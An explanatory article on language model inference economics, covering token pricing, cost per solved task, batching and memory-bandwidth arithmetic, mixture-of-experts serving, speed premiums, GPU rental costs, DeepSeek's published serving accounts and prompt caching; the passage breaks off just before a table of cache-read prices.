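# Inference cost per unit of capability and the comparison of language model prices

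## What a model's price measures and what distorts it

Companies sell access to large language models by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of a word. Buyers and analysts commonly compare models by their price per million tokens. They weigh that price, or the bill for a standard set of tasks, against the model's score on tests of ability. A model that scores high for little money looks efficient, and a fall in the price of a given score looks like technical progress.

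A company chooses the price of its model, and the computation the model needs is one influence on that choice. Others are how busy the company's chips are, how much profit it wants or how much loss it will accept, and how it charges for text the model has processed before. Two models that need the same computation can therefore have very different prices, and a price can drop overnight while the model stays the same.

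### Tokens, parameters and computation

A token is about four characters of English text, or three-quarters of a word, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's price page for its Claude models. The exact count depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different models use different tokenizers. Prices generally refer to a model's own tokens, according to *Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. A dollar can therefore buy more text from one model than from another with the same price per token.

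A model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer sets by training. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. In one forward pass, the network combines its input with these numbers, layer by layer, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. Processing a prompt costs less per token than writing an answer, because the network can work through many of the prompt's tokens at the same time.

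The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Each parameter in use contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Only the parameters that a token passes through, called active parameters, count toward its computation. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, even if it has two trillion parameters in total.

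In training, the developer runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, because calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. The developer pays for training before the first sale, while inference costs money on every request. Selling below the cost of inference loses money on each answer. Whether the price should also recover the cost of training is a business decision.

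The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access. A closed model can be sold only by companies its developer allows, and outsiders usually do not know how many parameters it has. This matters a great deal when comparing efficiency, because the parameter count is the main thing one would want to know.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Analysts often combine several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, lists nine evaluations in the current Intelligence Index, ranging from software engineering to office work and physics.

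### How an API bill adds up

Developers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider charges separate rates for new input, for input that it processed in an earlier request and can reuse from memory (a cache read), and for output. The table gives standard rates from November 2026, in dollars per million tokens, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

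| Model | Fresh input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |

Astra and Fable 5.2, the top models of rival companies, have the same input rate and the same output rate. The versions before them also matched, at $10 for input and $50 for output. The rival models are unlikely to have needed exactly equal computation both times, so each company probably considers the other's prices when setting its own.

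Anthropic works through the bill for a one-hour coding session on an older model, Claude Opus 5, which costs $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. The session consumes 50,000 input tokens, for 25 cents, and 15,000 output tokens, for 37.5 cents. A charge of 8 cents for the running time brings the total to 70.5 cents. Output makes up less than a quarter of the tokens and more than half of the bill. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, at a tenth of the input rate, the total falls to 52.5 cents. (The example leaves out the fee for storing that text in the first place.)

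Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens as output even when they hide them from the customer. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a request to Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, which costs about 0.9 cents. Adding 10,000 hidden reasoning tokens raises the cost to roughly 11 cents.

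Prices also vary with the terms of service. OpenAI takes 40% off the standard rate for eligible background requests that may take up to eight hours, and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service. A million fresh input tokens on the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, can therefore cost $4.80 or $24. Part of the difference reflects cost, because fast service uses more hardware per token, but neither price measures the model's efficiency. Large customers may pay even less, since some providers, such as Anthropic, negotiate volume discounts case by case.

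### The chart and what readers take from it

The usual chart shows a capability score on the vertical axis and dollars on the horizontal axis. Artificial Analysis plots each model by its Intelligence Index score and its average cost per task. To calculate that cost, the firm multiplies the number of tokens of each type that the model used on each evaluation by the price of that type, divides the total by the number of tasks, and combines the results using the same weights as the index. The firm marks a "most attractive quadrant", where scores are high and costs are low, and draws a Pareto line through the models that no other model beats on both score and cost.

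Cost per task is a better axis than price per token because it includes the cost of long answers and long reasoning. Simpler charts use a blended price, which averages token prices over an assumed mix and depends heavily on that mix. Artificial Analysis assumes seven cache reads and two fresh input tokens for every output token, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $5.88 per million tokens. In a study of price trends, the research group Epoch AI assumed three input tokens for every output token and no caching, which would put the same model at $16.

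One conclusion people draw from these charts is which model is more efficient. The software developer Willison (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese open-weight model, might be the "best value-per-intelligence model" on offer. OpenAI announced that with GPT-6 Astra it held "the majority of the cost-efficiency frontier" on professional work and coding. But a price cut can move a model left on the chart without making it more efficient. When OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, it published a chart with Luna in a strong position. The blogger Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

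The other conclusion is about how fast AI is getting cheaper. To measure this, an analyst fixes a benchmark score and tracks the lowest price at which any model reaches it. Epoch AI found that such prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It did not model the causes, but acknowledged that thinner profit margins might explain some of the fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to a combination of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms, and tries to isolate the contribution of the algorithms.

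Dollars are the right unit for a buyer choosing a model. Someone who pays $1 instead of $4 for equally good work saves $3 now, whether the saving comes from better engineering or from an investor's money. The source of the saving matters for claims about efficiency or technical progress, because if the investor stops paying, the low price disappears even though the model needs the same amount of computation.

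### Taking the price apart

Two lines of arithmetic separate the influences:

> cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

> price per token = computation per token × cost per unit of computation × markup

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. A model that solves a task half the time needs two attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calls the result of this division the *cost of pass*. The price per token in the first line is an average over the customer's own mix of fresh input, cache reads and output.

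The serving cost of a token is the computation it requires multiplied by the cost per unit of computation. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of active parameters, and the unit cost covers chips, power and hosting. The markup is the price divided by the serving cost, so half of the price is margin at a markup of 2, and three-quarters is at a markup of 4. If a provider subsidises the price below the serving cost, the markup is below 1. A provider with a markup above 1 can still lose money overall after paying for training and staff.

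Scale lowers the cost per unit of computation, because a provider with heavy, steady traffic spreads the cost of each chip over more requests. Caching reduces the computation needed per input token, and it lowers the price to the extent that the provider passes on the saving. A subsidy lowers the markup.

The second line is true by definition, because the markup is whatever the other two factors don't account for. It explains nothing until someone measures the factors, which is hard to do for closed models. An outsider can look up the price, count the tokens and test the success rate, but companies usually disclose only the product of the computation, its unit cost and the markup, not the three separately.

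### A fourfold gap between equal models

Alder and Birch are two invented models from different providers. Each model has 100 billion active parameters and so needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per million tokens. For simplicity, each provider charges one rate for all tokens, $1 per million for Alder and $4 per million for Birch. The models get the same score on every benchmark, so Alder looks four times as efficient on a chart of score against price per token.

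By construction the computation is equal, so the gap has to come from the unit cost, the markup or both. Any of these combinations would produce it:

| Source of the gap | Alder: serving cost per million tokens | Alder: markup | Birch: serving cost per million tokens | Birch: markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's provider sells below cost | $2.00 | 0.5 | $2.00 | 2 |
| Birch's provider takes a very high margin | $0.50 | 2 | $0.50 | 8 |
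| Alder's provider computes more cheaply | $0.50 | 2 | $2.00 | 2 |
| Cheaper computation and a lower markup | $1.00 | 1 | $2.00 | 2 |

If Alder's provider sells below cost, it loses a dollar on every million tokens, and the price will last only as long as the provider is able and willing to cover the loss. If the provider has lower computing costs, the advantage is real but comes from the provider, not the model. Busy chips or cheap electricity could explain it, and Birch would cost just as little to run on the same machines. The chart can't show which of the four cases applies, because its two points are the same in each.

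Caching can open the same gap even when list prices are equal. Suppose both providers charge $4 per million tokens for fresh input and keep processed text in memory, and 79% of the input in a long job is this cached text. Alder's provider bills cached text at 20 cents per million tokens, while Birch's provider bills it at the full rate. The average input price per million tokens is then about $1 for Alder and $4 for Birch, although both providers avoid reprocessing the same text.

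The first line of the identity can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the flat rates are still $1 for Alder and $4 for Birch, but Alder writes 40,000 tokens per attempt and solves half of its tasks, while Birch writes 12,000 and solves three-quarters. Ignoring input, an attempt costs 4 cents with Alder and 4.8 cents with Birch, but a solved task costs 8 cents with Alder and 6.4 cents with Birch. The buyer should now choose Birch, which saves a fifth per solved task. The difference in computation is much larger, because Alder needs 80,000 tokens per solved task and Birch needs 16,000, at 200 billion FLOP per token for both models.

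## How computation, speed and scale set the cost of a token

Providers pay for chips by the hour and sell tokens, so the serving cost of a token is the chip time it takes multiplied by the hourly cost of the chip. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. A model's size largely determines the number of calculations per token, but chip time also depends on how long the chip waits for data from its own memory, which can be most of an hour. That wait depends on how many requests the chip handles together and how fast each customer wants the answer.

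*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the chip time from hardware specifications. The simplest calculation is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, running on a single chip with short texts.

### Memory and arithmetic

In each forward pass the chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its computing cores, and it has to do the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

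> chip-seconds per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

A model with N parameters, each stored in p bytes, takes up pN bytes. A chip with memory bandwidth B can read B bytes per second, so it needs pN/B seconds to read the whole model once. The batch size b is the number of requests the chip serves at the same time. Each time the chip reads the parameters, it generates the next token for every request in the batch, so each token accounts for 1/b of the reading time.

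The second term is the arithmetic, 2N operations per token divided by C, the number of operations the chip can perform per second. It does not contain b, because every request needs its own calculations. The two terms are equal at the break-even batch size:

> b* = pC / (2B)

N cancels out, so the break-even batch size, b*, is the same for small and large dense models on a given chip. Doubling the batch halves the cost of a token until the batch reaches b*. Beyond that, the cost stops falling and each customer waits longer, so Erdil advises a provider with more than b* requests to start a second copy of the model on another chip.

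Take a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits (two bytes) each on an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that remains in wide use. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at this precision and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which gives a b* of about 295. Reading the 16 billion bytes of the model takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip with a single request therefore computes for about a third of one percent of the time. At a rent of $2 an hour the costs are as follows:

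| Requests served at once | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.65 | 209 |
| 10 | $0.27 | 209 |
| 100 | $0.027 | 209 |
| 295 | $0.009 | 209 |
| 590 | $0.009 | 105 |

Every row has the same 16 billion FLOP per token, and the cost still varies by a factor of 295.

### From one cent to twenty

Nine-tenths of a cent is a lower bound. Erdil's fuller model assumes that chips sustain only 70% of their advertised arithmetic speed, which would raise the figure to 1.3 cents. The simple formula also leaves out the memory that each conversation occupies, the time that chips spend exchanging data when they share a model, the hours when too few requests arrive to keep the chips busy, and the cost of staff and software.

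In 2024, according to Artificial Analysis data cited by Erdil, Fireworks served Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens. Fireworks was the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, and its price was 22 times the floor. Its speed was nearly twice what one H100 can reach in the table, so it probably had to divide the model between chips.

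Suppose the provider used two chips, each reading half the parameters, at a combined cost of $4 an hour. With 14 requests running at 400 tokens per second each, the pair would produce 5,600 tokens per second at a cost of 20 cents per million, which leaves no margin. With 280 requests, the cost would fall to about one cent per million, and the price would be about 20 times the cost. Erdil estimates that providers charged less than twice their chip rent. If so, low traffic and high speed account for most of the gap between the floor and the price. That estimate depends on how much traffic the providers had, which they do not publish.

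### Reading input and writing output

A model processes the tokens of a prompt together, so a 2,000-token prompt works like a batch of 2,000, well above the break-even point, even if only one customer is using the chip. The model generates output one token per pass for each request, so the provider can fill the batch only by adding other customers' requests. Customers also mind a short wait before an answer starts less than they mind slow output, which gives the provider more freedom in scheduling the input.

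For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that chips reach about 17% of their sustainable arithmetic speed when generating output and probably 50% or more when processing input. Input should then cost about a third as much as output, which is close to the ratio of OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. The gap is wider for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose output costs five times as much as uncached input.

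Measurements on a large installation suggest a smaller difference between the cost of reading and writing tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 12 machines with eight H100s each, which handled reading and writing on separate chips. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, a machine could read 52,300 tokens per second or write 22,300, a ratio of 2.3. If other large models behave similarly, a provider that charges five times as much for output as for input marks up output more, and earns more of its profit from customers whose models write long answers.

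A token costs more to produce when the text before it is long. For each new token, the model reads the key-value cache, which stores numbers for every earlier token in the conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, so a larger batch does not spread the cost of reading it.

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters that stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of text, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of stored numbers for each new token. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so once a batch has about seven conversations of this length, reading their stored numbers takes longer than reading the parameters. At $2 an hour, reading the stored numbers alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however many customers share the chips. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses its stored numbers to about 60 kilobytes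 per token, so it would read about a sixth as much but do more arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later design, goes further by selecting the earlier tokens that matter most and skipping the rest. This can cut inference costs by more than half, according to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*.

Providers differ in how they charge for long texts. OpenAI doubles the input rate of its main models and adds 50% to the output rate once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. For most of its current models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, but its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive above 100,000 tokens. Under a flat rate, customers who send short requests subsidize those who send long ones, by an amount that depends on the model's undisclosed design.

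### Mixture-of-experts models need bigger crowds

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic, but it saves much less memory reading once many customers share the chips, because different tokens need different sub-networks, or experts. Erdil gives the average share of experts that the chips must read for a batch of b tokens:

> share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, and the formula treats the choice of experts as random. If a model has 256 experts and each token uses eight, s is 32. The chips then load 3% of the experts for one request, 27% for ten and 96% for 100. With 100 requests, they load nearly the whole model although each token uses a small part of it.

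Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) states that a provider of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion per token, needs significantly more users to reach the economies of scale that a dense model offers. As a rough estimate from Erdil's formula, the break-even batch is about 18 times as large, because in a large batch the reading time depends on all 671 billion parameters while the arithmetic time depends on only the 37 billion. On H100s, this raises the break-even batch from 295 requests to roughly 5,300. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need the same number of FLOP per token but would be much cheaper to serve to a small group of customers.

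Large providers deal with this by spreading the experts over many chips. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a copy of DeepSeek's own description, gives two reasons. The batches become much larger, so the chips multiply numbers more efficiently. Each chip also holds only a few experts, so it reads less memory per pass.

When the invented model with 256 experts serves 800 requests on one machine with eight chips, each expert receives an average of 25 tokens per pass. If the provider spreads the experts over 64 chips and pools 6,400 requests, each expert receives an average of 200 tokens each time its parameters are read. There are still 100 requests per chip, but each chip reads the parameters of four experts instead of 32. However, the machines have to send tokens to each other in every layer, and the provider has to keep popular experts from becoming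 a bottleneck. Only a company with thousands of simultaneous requests can run the model this way.

### Why fast answers cost more

In the table for the 8-billion-parameter model, speed does not depend on the batch size until the break-even point, so a provider on one chip gains nothing by turning customers away. The trade-off appears when a customer wants more speed than one chip can give. The provider then splits the model over more chips, which have to exchange partial results several times in each layer. Erdil's simplified formula for the time per token is:

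> seconds per token = 2Lrt(√G − 1) + pN / (GB)

G is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer (usually four) and t the delay of one step between neighbouring chips, about a millionth of a second. Adding chips shortens the reading time in the second term but lengthens the exchanges in the first. Llama 3 8B runs fastest on 11 chips, at 966 tokens per second, and any further chip slows it down. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* reports that on a standard machine with eight H100s, one common kind of exchange takes 30 microseconds even when the chips share only one byte.

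As a rule of thumb, the attainable speed of a dense model is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of its number of parameters. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, Erdil predicts 135 for 70 billion and 56 for 405 billion, in line with the speeds of leading providers in 2024.

In the simplified model, top speed costs only about three times the minimum. The real increase is steeper because the links between chips have limited bandwidth. Larger batches require the chips to exchange more data, so a provider must serve fewer customers at a time to be fast. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows this in measurements from 2026. The research firm ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3, on H100s and on the newer GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips connected by fast links. Costs are per million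 tokens of input and output combined, for requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Tokens per second for each user | Cost on H100 | Requests at once on H100 | Cost on GB200 | Requests at once on GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | about 95 | $0.082 | about 1,554 |
| 77 | $1.45 | about 31 | $0.091 | about 588 |
| 100 | $2.18 | about 16 | $0.11 | about 333 |

An 85% increase in speed multiplies the cost of a token by 3.7 on the H100 but raises it by only about a third on the GB200, because the GB200's fast links let many chips work together without long delays.

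Some techniques raise speed with little or no increase in cost. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which leaves the quality of the text unchanged. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, the speed of Llama 3.1 405B roughly doubles from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while its cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. Storing the parameters at lower precision can raise speed and reduce cost, though it can also make the answers worse. In Erdil's figures for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the cost from 70 to 23 cents per million tokens.

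Commercial providers sell the same model at several speeds, with different prices. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 at standard speed, $80 in a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as quick, and $20 for batch jobs that don't need an immediate answer. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $80, also twice the standard rate.

The doubling for fast service falls between the cost increases that SemiAnalysis measured on the two kinds of chip, so cost could explain it. But the premium has also fallen in ways that are hard to explain by cost. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate, while Mercer's *Claude Opus 4.8 pricing* reports only twice the standard rate for the next version. The price tracker CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed OpenAI's fastest tier at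 six times the standard rate in October 2026, compared with three times for GPT-6.2 Astra a month later. Better chips may explain some of the drop, and competition for impatient customers probably does too.

The speed of the standard service is also a commercial decision. Erdil found that the speeds offered in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast was worth about eight times as much. A provider whose customers care less about speed can choose a slower, cheaper setting, and its model will look more efficient on a chart that shows only price and score.

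### Traffic and idle hours

A chip costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. Running around the clock at the break-even batch size, the H100 in the first example would generate 5.3 billion tokens a day for $48 in rent. A company with only 53 million tokens of daily traffic still pays $48, so its cost per million tokens is 90 cents instead of 0.9 cents. In *The tokenomics of self-hosted LLMs* (2026), the software company Red Hat recommends dividing the full operating cost by the tokens actually processed, and points out that faster software does not lower this cost per token if demand stays the same. To lower it, the company has to attract more traffic or use fewer chips.

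A difference in traffic could explain the fourfold price gap between Alder and Birch, the two invented models with equal computation. As long as memory reading limits speed, a provider whose batches are only a quarter as full has four times the cost per token. Alder would then be cheaper because it is more popular, and its low price might explain part of that popularity.

Demand also varies over the day. Providers need enough chips for the busiest hour, so some chips sit idle at night. The blogger mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference* (2026), ranks companies by how well they can use this spare capacity. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can switch idle chips to training and research. Platforms that sell access to dozens of models can offset a quiet period for one model with a busy period for another. A business that runs one model for its own staff often has no other use for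 the chips.

Providers can also use discounts to fill quiet hours. In February 2025 DeepSeek began selling access to V3 at half price and to R1 at a quarter of the normal price between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025). Half-price batch services work similarly, since the provider can run the jobs whenever it has spare capacity and pack them into very large batches.

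### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

Large providers rarely publish what their service costs. DeepSeek did so in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, and *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) reproduces the main figures. In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time, the service received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which were read from its cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. The service ran on H800s, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour and calculated a daily cost of $87,072, which corresponds to an average of 1,814 chips.

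A machine with eight of these chips read 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, or wrote 14,800 output tokens per second. At $16 an hour, that is 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. If the whole cost of reading is assigned to uncached input, that input costs about 14 cents per million tokens. Multiplying the unit costs by the day's tokens gives the total that DeepSeek reported, about 42% of it for reading and 58% for writing.

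At R1's prices DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 in revenue. The company called this a cost profit margin of 545%, meaning that the profit would have been 5.45 times the cost. As a share of the price, the margin is 84.5%, and the markup, or price divided by cost, is about 6.5. The markup was higher on output than on input. DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million tokens of fresh input, about four times the serving cost, and the revenue total implies an output price of $2.19 per million tokens, about seven times the serving cost.

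DeepSeek's real revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure, Capital Brief reported. The company charged less for V3 than for R1, gave night-time discounts, and earned nothing from people who used its website or app for free. The cost figure excludes research and training, and what DeepSeek actually paid for its chips is unknown. Still, at the assumed rent, 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the chips, so DeepSeek could have given away a large part of its tokens without a loss on serving.

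The throughput figures are credible because outsiders came close to them. LMSYS reached 22,300 output tokens per second per machine with open-source software, at a cost of 20 cents per million. DeepSeek's cost of 30 cents per million came from real traffic with longer conversations. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each token DeepSeek's models generated had an average of 4,989 tokens before it, whereas the LMSYS test used prompts of 2,000 tokens.

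Slow service also helped to keep the cost down. At 21 tokens per second for each user, a machine that produces 14,800 tokens per second serves about 700 users at once, or 88 per chip. In Erdil's model, at the same $2 an hour, DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens when each user receives 116 tokens per second. DeepSeek's price was therefore not directly comparable with that of a faster American service.

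### Rents, newer chips and power

All these results scale with the price of a chip-hour, and renters no longer typically pay $2 an hour for an H100. SemiAnalysis puts the cost to a very large cloud company that owns its chips at $1.17 an hour. The other figures in the table are rents. The source for Amazon is mlechner, and the source for the October market is EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The last column applies each figure to the 8-billion-parameter model at its break-even batch.

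| How the provider gets an H100 | Date | Cost per hour | Floor per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership by a very large cloud company | July 2026 | $1.17 | 0.5 cents |
| Rental, index of actual transactions | October 2026 | $2.74 | 1.2 cents |
| Rental, median advertised price | October 2026 | $3.53 | 1.6 cents |
| Rental from Amazon on demand | February 2026 | $6.88 | 3.1 cents |

Two providers running the same model on the same chip with the same software could have costs that differ by a factor of almost six. Companies that sign multi-year contracts pay much less than those that rent by the hour. In February 2026 mlechner expected a three-year contract to cost little more than $1 an hour, but the customer also has to pay for the hours when demand is low.

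GPU rents rose during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40% in spring and attributes the increase to newly raised capital and growing demand for Claude and open-weight models. In early September the trading platform Ornn recorded an H100 price of $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that could not get newer chips had turned to older ones. Two of the newest chips, the B200 and B300, were priced at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). When rents rise, a provider that pays market rates can cut its token prices only if it gets more tokens out of each GPU-hour or accepts a lower markup.

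Newer chips produce far more tokens. In SemiAnalysis's measurements, a GB200 chip costs its owner $1.86 an hour, 1.6 times as much as an H100. But when each user receives 54 tokens per second, a token from the GB200 costs about a seventh as much as one from the H100, and at 100 tokens per second it costs a twentieth as much. The saving is smaller for providers that rent their chips. In September, Ornn's rental price for a B200, which belongs to the same generation as the GB200, was about twice that of an H100. At this ratio, the sevenfold saving falls to between five- and sixfold. Access to new chips can therefore give one provider a large cost advantage over another that sells the same model.

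Software improves quickly too, especially in the weeks after a model comes out. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, from its release in April. On AMD's MI355X chip, the model at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. Within a month AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold, mainly by replacing slow stand-in code with programs written for the chip. On Nvidia's B200, where the model ran well from the start, throughput still rose by about 70% in six weeks.

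By June, the lowest cost Shan and colleagues had found for V4 Pro was 15.6 cents per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user, on the GB300 NVL72, another cabinet of 72 linked chips. This is about half of DeepSeek's own figure from the previous year, even though V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as the earlier model and ran at more than twice the speed. However, SemiAnalysis counts the cost of owning the chips, while DeepSeek assumed a rental price.

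Cheap electricity lowers the cost of a token only slightly. Shan and colleagues put the total power demand of a B200, including its share of cooling and other equipment, at about 2.17 kilowatts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs 22 cents an hour, roughly an eighth of what an owner pays per hour for a GB200. Halving the electricity price would save a provider about 6% per token. Power matters more when a company cannot get enough of it, because the number of tokens it can produce per megawatt then limits how much it can sell. The six weeks of software work raised the B200's output from about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000, with the same chips and power connection.

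## How caching changes the price actually paid

Providers charge much less for input that a model has already processed, which makes up more than 90% of all input in long coding sessions. The price of this cached input can therefore matter more to a customer than the headline input price, and can determine which of two models is cheaper.

### What a provider stores

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the preceding text. The layer calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to give each earlier token a weight, then adds up their values in proportion to the weights. The next layer repeats this on the result with new queries, keys and values.

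A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same when someone adds text at the end. Once a layer has processed a token, it no longer uses that token's query. After a model reads a 10,000-token prompt, the provider therefore holds 10,000 keys and 10,000 values for each layer. These form the key-value cache, which the model uses anyway while writing its answer. Prompt caching means keeping this cache after the answer is finished, in case another request begins with the same text.

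When such a request arrives, the provider's software looks for the longest stored prefix that matches the beginning of the new prompt. It loads that prefix's keys and values and runs the forward pass only over the tokens that follow. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, skipping 100,000 tokens saves about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI found that every 10,000 fresh tokens added about 0.22 seconds to the wait for Claude Opus 5's first word, so a cached prefix of 100,000 tokens also saves the customer about two seconds.

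The match has to be exact from the first token, because each key and value depends on everything before it, so changing a word near the start of a prompt makes almost the whole cache useless. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists common ways to lose the cache. Editing one tool's description discards everything, since the tool descriptions come first, and switching between standard and fast service discards everything except those descriptions. A customer who includes the current time in the text marked for caching pays to store that text on every request and never reuses it. *Don’t Break the Cache* (2026), an evaluation of prompt caching in long agent tasks, recommends moving changeable content to the end of the standing instructions and leaving changeable tool results out of the cache. This gave more consistent benefits than caching everything, which sometimes made responses slower.

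### What a cached token still costs

The stored numbers take up memory between requests. Mistral Large 2 needs about 360 kilobytes per token and DeepSeek-V3 about 70. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at $2 an hour per chip, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs about 75 cents for Mistral Large 2 and 15 cents for DeepSeek-V3. Providers can move idle caches to the host computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower to read. According to SemiAnalysis' *Prefix cache hit rate*, the cost of a cached token differs greatly between the two kinds of memory.

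Much of the attention work also remains with caching, because the model still has to compare each new token's query with the keys of the whole conversation, cached or not. In Epoch AI's measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, processing another 10,000 uncached tokens took 0.14 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and 0.32 seconds when it was a million. The increase comes from attention to the earlier text. The extra time stayed nearly constant for two Claude models, which suggests that Anthropic uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses such a form in three of every four layers.

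OpenAI passes on some of this cost through its surcharge for long prompts, which also doubles the price of cached input. With the GPT-5.6 models, reading 900,000 cached tokens therefore costs 18 times as much as reading 100,000, compared with nine times as much at Anthropic's flat rate.

### Writes, reads and expiry

Every cache read depends on an earlier cache write, in which the provider processes new input and stores the result. Most providers store input automatically and charge the normal input rate the first time, but Woolf (2026) noted in May that Anthropic has a separate fee for writes. The fee is 1.25 times the input rate for five minutes of storage and twice the input rate for an hour. Each read restarts the storage period at no extra charge.

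For Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens, 100,000 tokens cost 40 cents as plain input, 50 cents as a five-minute cache write and 2 cents as a cache read. The five-minute write saves money from the first reuse, since a write and a read cost 52 cents and processing the text twice costs 80. The one-hour write costs 80 cents and saves money from the second reuse.

Pauses are expensive because the cache expires. A developer who leaves a conversation of 100,000 tokens for six minutes pays 50 cents to store it again instead of 2 cents to read it. Anthropic counts the cache's five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, the customer has about one minute to reply before the cache expires.

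The discount for cache reads varies a good deal. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic for Claude, Woolf for DeepSeek and GPT, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* for Kimi K3.

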